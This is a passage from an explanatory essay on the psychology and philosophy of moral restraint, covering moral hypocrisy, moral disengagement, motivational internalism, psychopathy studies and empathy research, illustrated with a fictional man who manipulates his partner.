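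In these experiments, after the researchers led people to feel morally superior, those with a stronger moral identity were less likely to take the shorter task openly. But among people who chose to use a coin or other randomizer, those with a stronger moral identity were no less likely to cheat with it. Dong and colleagues conclude that moral identity improves how people behave in public but not in private.

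If this is generally true, we can't rely on moral identity to prevent manipulation, because manipulation is usually easy to deny. Nobody can prove that Irving is sulking on purpose, and Batson's participants likewise didn't expect anyone to check their coins. But Hertz and Krettenauer point out that if people only wanted to *appear* moral, it would be hard to explain why those who say morality matters to them behave better at all. They suggest that there may be two kinds of moral identity, one about showing others that you are good and the other about living up to your own values. If so, an average across both would not show how much the second kind restrains people.

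In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Elizabeth Thompson also offer a less cynical explanation, that some people sincerely intend to be fair but give up once they see what they would lose by it. Batson and Thompson found evidence of this as well as of hypocrisy. Irving might sincerely resolve to let Tonya make up her own mind, and keep to it until she starts leaning towards the answer he doesn't want.

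It is unclear how much the hypocrites fooled themselves. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) found that people would let a coin toss decide how to divide some money only if they could fudge the result. This looks more like planning than self-deception, since someone who believed they would be fair would not mind losing the chance to cheat.

Sie thinks that psychologists have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion. If two people kneel to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and both notice an expensive bracelet on the pavement at the same moment, it would be awkward for one to grab it without acknowledging the other. But someone who arrived first and found it alone would hardly feel obliged to toss a coin with people who came later. Batson's participants may have seen themselves as lucky in the same way until the experimenters brought up fairness. Sie concludes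 that people care so much about morality that merely calling a principle moral can confuse them about what they ought to do and about their own reasons for acting.

This is a good defence of the people who took the better task without flipping the coin, but a weaker one of those who flipped it, lost and took the better task anyway.

### A manipulator's excuses

People who want to think well of themselves can also keep their principles and change how they describe what they did. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this *moral disengagement*. On his account, people usually behave well because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But they will condemn themselves only if they see that the act was wrong, that they were responsible for it, that it did harm, and that the victim deserved better. If they can avoid seeing any one of these things, they can violate their principles without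 condemning themselves.

Bandura described eight ways of doing this. Suppose Irving has talked Tonya out of a job in another city by hinting that he would fall apart without her. He considers himself an honest man, so he might tell himself any of the following:

- She'll be happier living near her family (*moral justification*).
- He was only "being open about his feelings" (*euphemistic labelling*).
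- Her former partner used to threaten her, which is much worse (*advantageous comparison*).
- His therapist told him to say what he needs (*displacement of responsibility*).
- All her friends were asking her to stay too (*diffusion of responsibility*).
- There will be other jobs (*disregarding or distorting the consequences*).
- She's like a child about these things and can't really think for herself (*dehumanization*, in a mild form).
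- She shouldn't have sprung the news on him (*attribution of blame*).

Some of these may be true. Tonya may well be happier near her family, and perhaps her friends did ask her to stay. They are still excuses, because Irving looked for them after deciding what he wanted and would have found others if Tonya had had no family or friends.

Manipulation is easier to excuse than most kinds of wrongdoing. Tonya turned down the job herself, and may even have said that she wanted to stay, so Irving can treat the outcome as her decision and forget how he brought it about. A burglar can't easily believe that the owner chose to give him her jewellery. The harm to Tonya is also hard to see, because nobody knows what her life in the other city would have been like.

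People can also use past good behaviour as an excuse, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. Irving might feel entitled to use a little emotional blackmail on Tonya because he spent last weekend repairing her roof. In *Influences of past moral behavior*, Ferguson (2024) pooled 217 results from 31,242 people to see how they behaved after a good deed. Good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured whether people went on to do something bad, rather than whether they stopped doing good. Manipulating a friend is bad behaviour, so we should expect licensing in cases like Irving's.

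An excuse that Irving invents after manipulating Tonya can't explain why he did it. But it could make manipulation easier the next time, because he will remember what he did as being open about his feelings rather than as blackmail.

### Whether intelligence makes excuses easier

Two lines of research seem to give weak support to the idea that clever people are better at finding excuses not to act on their moral beliefs. The idea is plausible because clever people can think of more arguments and may find it easier to spot an exception that applies to them.

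Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, tested the verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning of 1,320 people. The participants also completed a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on a few basic kinds of intuition. The questionnaire covers six: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. People with higher reasoning scores endorsed all six less strongly, whereas earlier research had suggested that intelligent people might care more about protecting individuals and less about tradition and the group.

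Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports modest associations between higher cognitive ability and weaker moral foundations. They appeared in two separate samples, and the researchers had registered their predictions for the second in advance. The researchers speculate that clever people may use their reasoning to play down moral rules that get in their way.

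The study measured how strongly people agreed with moral statements, not how they behaved, so it doesn't show that moral beliefs govern behaviour. The link between moral attitudes and behaviour is loose. Someone who thinks carefully about a sweeping statement may agree with it less because she can think of exceptions, but she may be no more likely than anyone else to make an exception for herself. The six moral foundations also don't include honesty or respect for other people's judgement. If weaker agreement with moral statements made intelligent people more manipulative, we would expect some sign of it in the large studies of the Dark Triad, but those studies found correlations with intelligence close to zero.

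Another large study suggests a different conclusion. Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, tested 15,552 Australian adult job applicants. According to PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, the more intelligent applicants put more emphasis on benevolence and universalism (concern for people in general) and less on security, tradition and conformity. The link with benevolence came entirely from the part of intelligence that reflects acquired knowledge, not from skill at unfamiliar problems.

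Job applicants have a reason to sound benevolent, and the more intelligent ones may be better at it. But the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Researchers usually score this kind of values questionnaire by comparing each answer with the person's own average, so someone could agree only weakly with moral statements in general and still rank kindness above tradition.

The other line of research tests reasoning more directly. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, divided 1,111 American adults into groups and showed each person a small table of results from an invented experiment. Some groups had to work out whether a skin cream helped. Suppose 200 out of 300 people who used a cream got better, compared with 80 out of 100 who didn't use it. The 200 is easy to notice because it is the largest number, but only 67% of the users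 recovered, compared with 80% of the others, so the cream seems to do harm. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers did better on this problem.

The remaining groups saw the same figures presented as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. This time people's politics affected their answers, and skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer was one they liked. Among highly numerate people, those who would welcome the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues argue that everyone tries the easy method first and stops if they like the answer it gives, but that when they don't like it, numerate people can look again and find the mistake.

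This would be a good model of a clever manipulator. Irving would accept "she's happier here" without examining it, and use his intelligence only to find flaws in arguments that he had treated her badly.

However, the finding has mostly failed to replicate. The original estimate of the difference between the two gaps was imprecise, at 20 points with a margin of error of 16. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one earlier independent study that reproduced the result, six that did not, and three with mixed results. Kahan and Peters had replied that failures might be due to small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people on gun control and four other divisive issues. They drew participants from a panel designed to represent the American population, after checking with one of the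 original researchers that it was representative enough.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics. This bias was no larger among numerate people, who were more accurate than others whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the bias was smaller among numerate people, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* also found that people favoured answers that suited their politics to about the same extent whatever their skill with numbers.

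The best evidence suggests that intelligent people are about as biased as everyone else. Intelligence doesn't seem to make them better at deceiving themselves, but it doesn't protect them from it either. Drouvelis and Pearce's results on lying for charity are limited evidence that intelligent people may be quicker to accept a good cause as an excuse.

These results may not carry over to excuses for manipulation. A table of figures has a correct answer, and a numerate person who works it out will find it hard to ignore. Whether Irving was unfair to Tonya is a matter of judgement, so a clever person in his position could keep finding points in his own favour without making a mistake that anyone could point out. Irving also has more to gain than the participants did, since their answers about handguns didn't affect their lives. Researchers would have to test clever and less clever people on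 excuses for their own bad behaviour to find out whether these differences matter.

Irving makes excuses because he would feel bad without them, so he may be ashamed if Tonya tells him that his therapist did not advise him to threaten a breakdown. The same remark would not help her against someone who agreed that he had manipulated her and that it was wrong, but felt nothing.

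## Can someone know that manipulation is wrong and not care?

Suppose Tonya confronts Irving about the job he talked her out of, and he says, "Yes, I manipulated you, and it was wrong." He isn't ashamed and makes no excuses, and a week later he does the same thing to someone else. If he sincerely judges that he acted wrongly, but that judgement gives him no motive to stop, philosophers would call him an *amoralist*. A weak-willed man is different because he feels some reluctance but gives in anyway. The people who cheated with Batson's coin are also different because they at least wanted to look fair.

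Philosophers disagree about whether an amoralist could exist. *Motivational internalists* think every sincere moral judgement brings some motive to act on it, so they regard the amoralist as a contradiction. *Externalists* think the motive comes from something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be a decent person. Most people have these, but externalists think someone could lack them and still know right from wrong. Convincing Irving that guilt trips are wrong would always give him at least a little restraint if internalists are right, but might give him none if externalists are.

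### Why moral judgements usually move people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the main argument for internalism with a woman named Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic because she thinks abortion is wrong. If someone persuades her that it is permissible, we would expect her to stop protesting. People's motives generally change when their moral judgements change. Internalists can explain this easily, since on their view the motive comes with the judgement.

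The philosopher Michael Smith argues that externalists can't explain well why Jones's motives follow her judgements wherever these lead. He thinks they can only explain it by giving her a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Smith finds this an unattractive picture of a good person and calls such motivation "a fetish or moral vice." Someone who refrained from tricking Tonya only because tricking people is wrong would care about avoiding wrong acts, not about Tonya.

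David Copp and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir reply that a good person can care both about being moral and about other people directly. Svavarsdóttir adds that the desire to be moral can produce this direct concern, which then no longer depends on that desire. Irving might stop guilt-tripping Tonya because he wants to be decent, and find a few months later that her feeling guilty bothers him in itself.

The main argument for externalism is that we seem able to imagine an amoralist easily. People who know what morality requires sometimes ask why they should be moral, and the question makes sense. The encyclopedia also describes a woman who spends 20 years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. Then she decides she has done enough, and though she still thinks she ought to help, she no longer feels any inclination to. She isn't depressed, and she hasn't forgotten what "ought" means.

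Externalists still have to explain why moral judgements motivate most people so reliably. David Brink suggests that sympathy, as Hume thought, may be a deep and widely shared part of human psychology. Moral motivation would then be common and predictable without being necessary. This explanation gives no reason to expect moral motivation in an agent that lacks both sympathy and any substitute for it.

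### Mouthing the word "wrong"

Internalists usually say that an apparent amoralist doesn't mean what he says. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. A criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. Similarly, an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids without seeing anything wrong with eating them.

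Many people probably do talk this way at times. But internalists can't dismiss every amoralist like this unless they can detect the inverted commas by something other than the missing motive. If they argue that Irving doesn't really think guilt trips are wrong because the thought doesn't move him, they assume what externalists deny. Their case would be stronger if such people also made mistakes, such as misjudging unfamiliar cases or failing to see why an act is wrong.

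Depression raises a different problem for internalism. A severely depressed woman may be certain that she ought to ring her lonely father, yet feel no inclination to do so. Her judgement is sincere, so many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people under certain conditions. Smith's condition is that the person is practically rational, and Dreier's is that she is psychologically normal.

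*Deferred internalism* allows still more exceptions. On this view, a moral judgement need not move the person who makes it, as long as some suitably connected moral judgement comes with a motive. This allows for the woman who stopped helping the poor, because her earlier judgements moved her for 20 years. Tresan also considers a communal version, in which the connected judgements can belong to other people. Irving could then be completely indifferent to morality, as long as the rest of his community was not.

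These versions are easier to defend, but they give Tonya less assurance. If being practically rational includes being moved by one's own moral judgements, an indifferent Irving is not practically rational, but he is no less dangerous. The distinction between internalism and externalism also becomes less clear. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves but may fail to do so in someone exhausted or depressed. Smith allows for similar failures, yet he considers himself an internalist while Shafer-Landau considers himself an externalist.

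### Pyjamas and punches

Psychopaths seem to be the most promising candidates for real amoralists. Their intelligence scores are close to other people's, so they can presumably learn what others consider wrong. Cleckley thought they had a kind of moral colour-blindness. A colour-blind person can learn from others that tomatoes are red, and a psychopath might learn in the same way that cruelty is wrong. That would fit internalism. Externalism would be better supported if psychopaths fully grasped that cruelty is wrong and didn't care.

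Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* reviews the experiment that has attracted the most attention from philosophers. In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair gave psychopaths the *moral/conventional task*, which tests whether someone distinguishes moral rules from customs. Children can usually do this from about the age of three. They think it is all right for pupils to speak without raising their hands if a teacher allows it, but most think hitting is wrong even if she allows it, because it hurts someone. Blair tested ten men held at a treatment facility, and six of them failed to draw the distinction as other people did.

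The psychopaths treated customs as moral rules, as though wearing pyjamas to a restaurant were as bad as hitting someone. Blair had expected the opposite mistake, that they would treat moral rules as mere customs. Sackris points out that men in a secure institution have a good reason to seem especially moral. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, add that the scenarios were designed for children. They also find it odd that young psychopaths make the reverse mistake and treat most of the acts as permissible. If a lack of emotion caused these mistakes, it is unclear why its effect would reverse as psychopaths grew up.

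Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl repeated the test with 109 prisoners in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They made the prisoners sort wrongs into the two kinds, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well a prisoner did, although some facets of psychopathy helped to explain the results. Psychopaths may therefore differ from other people in a more specific way, but this study does not support the idea that they are generally unable to recognize moral wrongs.

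Sackris writes that attempts to replicate Blair's result have "failed without exception." That goes too far, because Cima and colleagues, whose study he lists, used a different test.

### Trolleys and poisoned coffee

Cima and colleagues suspected that psychopaths understand right and wrong normally. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 men who had no convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas about whether to harm someone for some benefit, usually to other people. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to send a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In the other 14, it was physical and direct, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were less willing to cause direct harm than impersonal harm, with no significant difference between the groups.

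The men also rated how important it was to keep a promise to a friend, not to steal, and so on. Again, the psychopaths' scores were much like everyone else's. Cima and colleagues added these questions in case the psychopaths were lying about the dilemmas, but anyone who lied about the dilemmas could have lied on these questions too.

With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The psychopaths were more willing to cause harm in 8 of the 11 direct dilemmas where other people would benefit, and in four of these they differed from the other groups by 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you" do it, which is about what someone would choose, not what is right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy and colleagues found that what people would choose can differ from what they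 judge to be right. If so, Cima and colleagues asked the question more likely to reveal a difference, and they may have found none because their sample was small.

The second half of their title has even less support. A stress test significantly raised levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, in the other men but not in the psychopaths. However, someone who stays calm under stress can still care about keeping his promises. The psychopaths had also committed serious crimes, including murder, which shows that any moral motive they had was too weak to stop them. But they may still have had one, whereas an amoralist has none.

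Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, looked for a subtler difference. They gave 20 psychopaths and 25 other inmates of a Wisconsin prison 48 short stories, each with four versions. In one story, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The versions differ in whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and in which it actually is. The prisoners rated what she did from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable).

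Psychopaths and other prisoners gave almost identical ratings when someone did harm on purpose (1.37 and 1.40) and when someone tried to and failed (2.40 and 2.41). They differed only on accidents, as when Grace poisons her friend with powder from a container labelled "sugar". Psychopaths rated these 4.63 on average, and the other prisoners rated them 3.84.

Young and colleagues think most people feel something about the friend's death and blame Grace a little for it, even though she meant no harm. They think psychopaths feel less and so judge her by her intention alone. Psychopaths may instead concentrate on what the story says Grace believed and pay less attention to how it ends. The difference between psychopaths and non-psychopaths only just reached statistical significance, and 19 prisoners with intermediate psychopathy scores answered much like the non-psychopaths. It is also hard to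 call the psychopaths' answer a mistake, because many people would say on reflection that Grace did nothing wrong, and Young and colleagues describe the psychopaths' answer as in a sense the more rational one.

The same problem affects much of the research on dilemmas. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Most used dilemmas like the trolley cases, and Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the atypical answer. But a utilitarian such as Singer might give that answer on principle. The other studies scored people on the reasons they gave. For example, when asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, people scored higher if they appealed to general principles and lower if they appealed to self-interest.

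Overall, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.14 with atypical answers, so the two shared about 2% of their variation. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for reasoning, though the figure for reasoning was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that the true figure may be lower than 0.14, although this difference fell just short of significance. Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopaths don't have a pronounced general moral deficit, though they may differ from other people in subtle ways.

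*Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposing moral decisions, so a single psychopathy score may hide these differences. Correlations in the meta-analysis also ranged from -0.41 to 0.67 across individual samples, several of which contained only a few dozen people.

Marshall and colleagues found a somewhat clearer pattern in what people consider relevant to right and wrong. In a separate analysis of six studies, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether an act harmed someone (-0.26) or was unfair (-0.17), the considerations that ought to trouble a manipulator. In an experiment described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, some American online workers said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy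 differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. So "they know but don't care" may be too simple, since not caring about harm seems to affect a person's moral opinions a little as well as his behaviour.

### Judging an act wrong and minding that you did it

If psychopaths mostly give normal moral answers, something else must explain how they behave. Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) thought it might be moral identity, in *Moral identity in psychopathy*. Someone who sees himself as honest has a reason not to deceive Tonya besides knowing it is wrong, because deceiving her would conflict with how he sees himself.

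Glenn and colleagues surveyed volunteers on a research website and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and education, people with more psychopathic traits had a much weaker moral identity (-0.55, on a scale that reads much like a correlation). On a second questionnaire, people with more of these traits attached less importance to being honest or generous. The traits had no overall link with the importance of being funny, athletic or logical, so these people weren't just indifferent to every good quality. Weak moral identity was also linked more closely to the callous and manipulative part of psychopathy than to the impulsive and antisocial part.

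A second study, with 214 new volunteers, tested whether differences in moral judgement could explain the link between psychopathic traits and weaker moral identity. People with more psychopathic traits were somewhat more willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. But when Glenn and colleagues took these answers into account, the link hardly changed, going from -0.57 to -0.54. It seems that someone can judge much as others do without thinking that being moral is an important part of who they are.

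This suits externalists, who can say that the volunteers with few psychopathic traits have a desire to be moral that the others lack. However, some of the link probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. One measures callousness and manipulativeness, and the other measures how much respondents value being caring and fair, so a callous person will give similar answers to both. Glenn and colleagues also didn't observe anyone's behaviour. Moral identity generally predicts behaviour only weakly, so a lack of it is unlikely to fully explain why psychopaths manipulate people.

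### After damage to the frontal brain

The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, are better evidence against internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these patients perform normally on many tests of intelligence and reasoning, and Roskies says they can still judge how people ought to behave. But they have great difficulty behaving that way themselves, a condition researchers have called *acquired sociopathy*.

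Most people's skin conducts electricity slightly better for a moment when they see something emotionally charged. These patients lack this response, which Roskies takes as evidence that they have no motive to do what they say is right. She calls them a "walking counterexample" to internalism.

One advantage of this example is that the patients were not always like this. A psychopath may plausibly never have learned what "wrong" means, but someone injured as an adult presumably knew before the injury. If he no longer knows, he must have lost that knowledge while keeping his vocabulary and his reasoning. But deferred internalism can easily account for him, because his moral judgements moved him before the injury.

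Roskies's critics dispute almost every step of her argument. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue variously that the patients lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only to report what other people call right or wrong, and that they do have moral motives. Michael Cholbi doubts that they have moral beliefs, and Philip Gerrans and Kennett think their agency is too damaged for them to make genuine moral judgements. Jesse Prinz doesn't think the evidence shows that they judge without emotion.

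The skin test seems particularly weak. It measures emotional arousal, but people often do what they think is right without noticeable emotion, for example when they return a library book. A patient could also have a moral motive but fail to act on it because he can't stick to a plan.

The patients' moral judgements may not be entirely normal either. Young and colleagues report that, on the test about Grace and the coffee, such patients judged failed attempts to harm people, including attempted murder, more leniently than others did. Cima and colleagues cite research in which these patients were more willing than other people to endorse direct harm, such as pushing the man off the footbridge, when it would greatly benefit others. Their answers to most other dilemmas were normal. So the patients are a less clear counterexample than Roskies suggests, though they clearly know much more about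 right and wrong than their behaviour reflects.

### Why better experiments would not settle it

Suppose researchers find a man who answers every moral question correctly, including unfamiliar ones, and explains his answers well. They also have a flawless way to detect motives, and they find that he has no moral ones. Externalists would say that he is an amoralist, so internalism is false. A committed internalist would say that he has an excellent theory of what other people call wrong but doesn't judge anything to be wrong himself.

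Externalists and internalists disagree about what counts as a moral judgement. Externalists require only that a person use moral words competently and sincerely, while internalists also require that the judgement motivate the person, at least in normal conditions. The experiment can show that the man meets only the external
standard, but it can't show which standard is correct.

The opposite result would be no more decisive. If every psychopath failed the moral/conventional task badly, externalists could reply that people need certain feelings to *learn* about morality, much as they need ears to learn a spoken language. It wouldn't follow that nobody could have the knowledge without the feelings. Internalists claim that an amoralist is impossible, and finding people who aren't amoralists can't prove that, however many there are.

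Prinz suggests treating internalism as a claim about human psychology. Experiments would then be relevant, since they could show whether people ever make moral judgements without the usual motives. But researchers would first have to agree on how to recognise a moral judgement without relying on whether a motive is present.

### How philosophers have used psychopaths

Despite these difficulties, many philosophers have written as if the facts about psychopaths were clear. Sackris gives several examples. Prinz wrote in 2007 that psychopaths "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't." Victor Kumar held that they make only "proto moral judgments", and Smith that they don't really make moral judgements, or at least not as typical people do. Sackris argues that the evidence for such claims is mixed at best. He cites a 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, who looked at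 25 years of research and concluded that clinically diagnosed psychopaths appear to be as able as other people to make moral judgements.

Some of the problems come from how researchers identify psychopaths. They usually require a score of at least 30 out of 40 on Hare's checklist, and few people score that high, so samples are small. Cima and colleagues used a cutoff of 26. The checklist also counts pathological lying as a symptom, so it is risky to rely on what psychopaths say about right and wrong. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues suspect that the checklist picks out people "united by nothing more than their moral transgressions." If so, psychopaths may not all think about morality in the same way.

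Brain scans haven't resolved the matter. Sackris describes two meta-analyses that included 16 of the same publications, but only one found reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions.

Sackris also argues, more boldly, that people make moral judgements with the same general abilities they use for other judgements. There would then be no separate moral faculty that could break down while the rest of the mind keeps working. In his view, psychopaths can't simply have weak emotions either, because they would then struggle to decide what to eat or wear.

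This argument is less convincing than Sackris's criticism of the evidence. Someone could feel strongly about his own lunch and hardly at all about other people's distress, and this would affect his moral judgements far more than most of his other judgements, even without a separate moral faculty. Sackris himself reports a 1997 study in which Blair and colleagues found that psychopaths reacted less than other men to pictures of crying faces but normally to pictures of threats.

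If the studies are too poor to show that psychopaths lack moral understanding, as he argues, they are also too poor to show that psychopaths understand morality perfectly and feel nothing. The meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues is the safest guide, and it suggests that psychopaths' answers to moral questions are, on average, only slightly unusual.

### Right answers and little restraint

For Tonya, the finding that matters is that the psychopaths in Young and colleagues' study condemned deliberate harm as much as the other prisoners did. Yet the psychopaths averaged 11.4 on the part of Hare's checklist that includes manipulativeness and callousness, compared with 5.0 for the others. Asking the men about right and wrong would therefore have revealed almost nothing about which of them were more manipulative.

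None of these studies included questions about guilt trips or emotional blackmail, and most of the dilemmas were about killing. Psychopaths might be more lenient than other people about manipulation, whose harm is easier to overlook than that of killing. The closest question was about keeping promises to friends, and a dishonest man would know the expected answer.

An internalist can insist that a man who says manipulation is wrong but feels no reluctance to do it has not really judged it wrong. That may be correct, but Tonya can't tell from Irving's words whether he judges manipulation wrong or only means that other people call it wrong. Even if she knew his judgement was sincere, internalism would guarantee only that he had *some* motive to leave her alone, and that motive could be far weaker than his wish to keep her in town.

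## Does empathy hold people back from manipulating others?

Irving might stop manipulating Tonya without judging anything right or wrong. Suppose he hints that he couldn't cope if she moved away, then sees that she is upset and feels so bad for her that he changes the subject. His feeling is an example of affective empathy. Empathic people seem to treat others a little better than average, but the difference is surprisingly small, given that many people would expect empathy to be the main thing that stops us from using each other. Hardly any of the research measures manipulation.

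### How another person's distress could stop someone

Hume compared people's minds to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves, the others move too. On his account, Irving sees Tonya crying and forms an idea of her sadness, which becomes so vivid that he feels sad himself. Hume called this *sympathy*, though most people would now call it empathy. It would give Irving a passion that opposes his wish to keep Tonya in town, and Hume thought reason could never produce one.

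Hume's friend Adam Smith gave imagination a larger part. He thought we feel for other people by picturing ourselves in their situation, so we can feel things that they don't. For example, we may blush for a man who has no idea how rude he is being. This matters for manipulation because the victim of a good trick often feels fine. When Irving promises Tonya a share of his business that he never means to give her, she is delighted. If he only caught her mood, he would be delighted too. For empathy to hold him back, he would have to imagine how she will feel when she finds out.

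In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair proposed that people have a *violence inhibition mechanism*, which interrupts what they are doing when they see someone in distress, much as some animals stop attacking a rival that shows submission. On his account, a child who hits his sister and sees her cry feels bad, and after this has happened often enough, just thinking about hitting her becomes unpleasant, which may restrain him from then on. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the related view that psychopaths can work out what others are thinking but feel little of what others feel, and so have trouble learning to connect harmful acts with distress.

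If Blair is right, manipulation should be harder to unlearn than hitting. A boy who flatters his grandmother to get sweets sees her smile.

Someone who feels bad about another person's suffering also may not help, because they could leave instead. Daniel Batson, the psychologist behind the coin-flipping experiments, had earlier tested whether empathy produces more than a wish to escape. In a 1981 study, he and his colleagues had female students watch another student, Elaine, who seemed to be getting electric shocks. The students watching could offer to take her place. If they declined, some would have to keep watching and others could go home. The researchers encouraged some of the women to empathize by telling them that Elaine was very similar to them.

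Among the women who could leave, 91% of those who thought Elaine was similar to them took her place, compared with 18% of those who thought she was different. Among those who would have had to keep watching, the figures were 82% and 64%. The women who thought she was different mostly seem to have wanted relief from an unpleasant sight, and most of them left if they could. Those who thought she was similar apparently wanted Elaine to stop suffering. Batson took this as evidence for his *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, that empathic concern gives people a genuine desire for someone else's good. Robert Cialdini and others have objected that people who identify strongly with someone may partly be helping themselves.

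Psychologists often distinguish *empathic concern*, compassion for someone who is suffering, from *personal distress*, a self-focused discomfort at seeing it. Burghart and Mier (2022) note in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* that researchers have repeatedly linked personal distress to antisocial behaviour. Personal distress would also be an unreliable restraint on Irving, because if all he minds is having to watch Tonya cry, he can send his hints by text message or switch to flattery.

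### Getting inside an opponent's head

Cognitive empathy gives even less protection, because a person needs it to swindle someone as much as to comfort them. Driver (2010) points out in *Caring and Empathy* that even a psychopath can take another person's perspective to work out what she would find plausible.

Experiments on bargaining show that it is useful to consider what the other side is thinking. In 2008 Adam Galinsky and colleagues had people negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer could not afford the seller's lowest price, so they could agree only if they found out what else the other side wanted. For instance, the seller was planning a long sailing trip and would need a job afterwards. Pairs reached a deal 76% of the time when a negotiator was told to think about the other side's thoughts, 54% when a negotiator was told to think about the other side's feelings, and 39%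 when neither instruction was given.

A deal like this benefits both sides and requires no manipulation. But Jason Pierce and colleagues reported in 2013 that thinking about a competitor's point of view made people more willing to deceive him and to use underhand negotiating tactics. Perspective-taking did not have this effect in cooperative situations. They suggested that people who imagine a rival's thoughts start to worry about what he might do to them, and decide to do it first. They called perspective-taking an amplifier of whatever relationship people are already in, which is close to what Côté and colleagues found about emotional skill and motives.

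People can be manipulative without being unusually good at reading others. Song and colleagues combined 42 studies in which 7,463 people did tasks that involved working out what somebody else was thinking or feeling. People with more psychopathic traits did worse. The difference was greater for the interpersonal and emotional traits, which include manipulativeness and callousness, than for impulsive and antisocial ones. Perhaps people who don't care what others feel put less effort into such tasks, or have had less practice. They may also not need much skill to manipulate someone. Janice's father needed little insight to know that his daughter would hate to make her parents ill with worry.

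### Empathy and harmful behaviour

If affective empathy restrains people, those who have more of it should do less harm. The best-known test is *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014), a meta-analysis of 106 results from studies of students, criminals and other adults. It found an average correlation of -0.11 between empathy and aggression.

Empathy and aggression share about 1.2% of their variation. If we split a large group of people in half by empathy, about 46% of the more empathic half would be more aggressive than the typical person, compared with about 54% of the less empathic half. The correlation was -0.09 for sexual aggression, -0.12 for physical aggression, and -0.20 for verbal aggression, which shares 4% of its variation with empathy. Verbal aggression is the closest of the three to manipulation because both work through words, but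 someone who screams insults is not usually trying to trick or pressure anyone into anything.

These figures surprised the researchers. Many treatments for aggressive offenders try to increase their empathy, and clinicians diagnose several disorders partly by its absence.

The results for young people are similar. In *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits*, Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues (2022) analysed 192 results and found correlations between empathy and aggression ranging from -0.06 to -0.26, depending on the kinds of empathy and aggression. *Callous-unemotional traits*, roughly the childhood version of the coldness in psychopathy, predicted aggression better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.37. So a general coldness towards others may matter more than whether a child feels what they feel. But Song and colleagues describe these traits as including aggressive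 and antisocial behaviour. If questionnaires count such behaviour as callousness, part of the stronger correlation comes from measuring the same behaviour twice.

Van Langen and colleagues (2014), in *The relation between empathy and offending*, compared offenders with non-offenders using 38 studies of 6,631 people. Offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and 0.19 lower on affective empathy (sharing those feelings), although we might expect them to understand their victims and not care. About 67% of non-offenders would score above the average offender on cognitive empathy, and about 58% on affective empathy.

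This seems to suggest that understanding people is a better restraint than feeling for them, which would count against the argument that cognitive empathy is only a tool. However, studies of offenders mostly cover people who got caught, and someone who misreads others may be more likely to get into a fight and less likely to talk his way out of trouble afterwards. Intelligence may also explain part of the gap. In an earlier meta-analysis, Darrick Jolliffe and David Farrington found the same pattern, but the link between low empathy and offending disappeared once they controlled for either intelligence or social class. The size of the gap in van Langen and colleagues' data also depended on which test researchers used.

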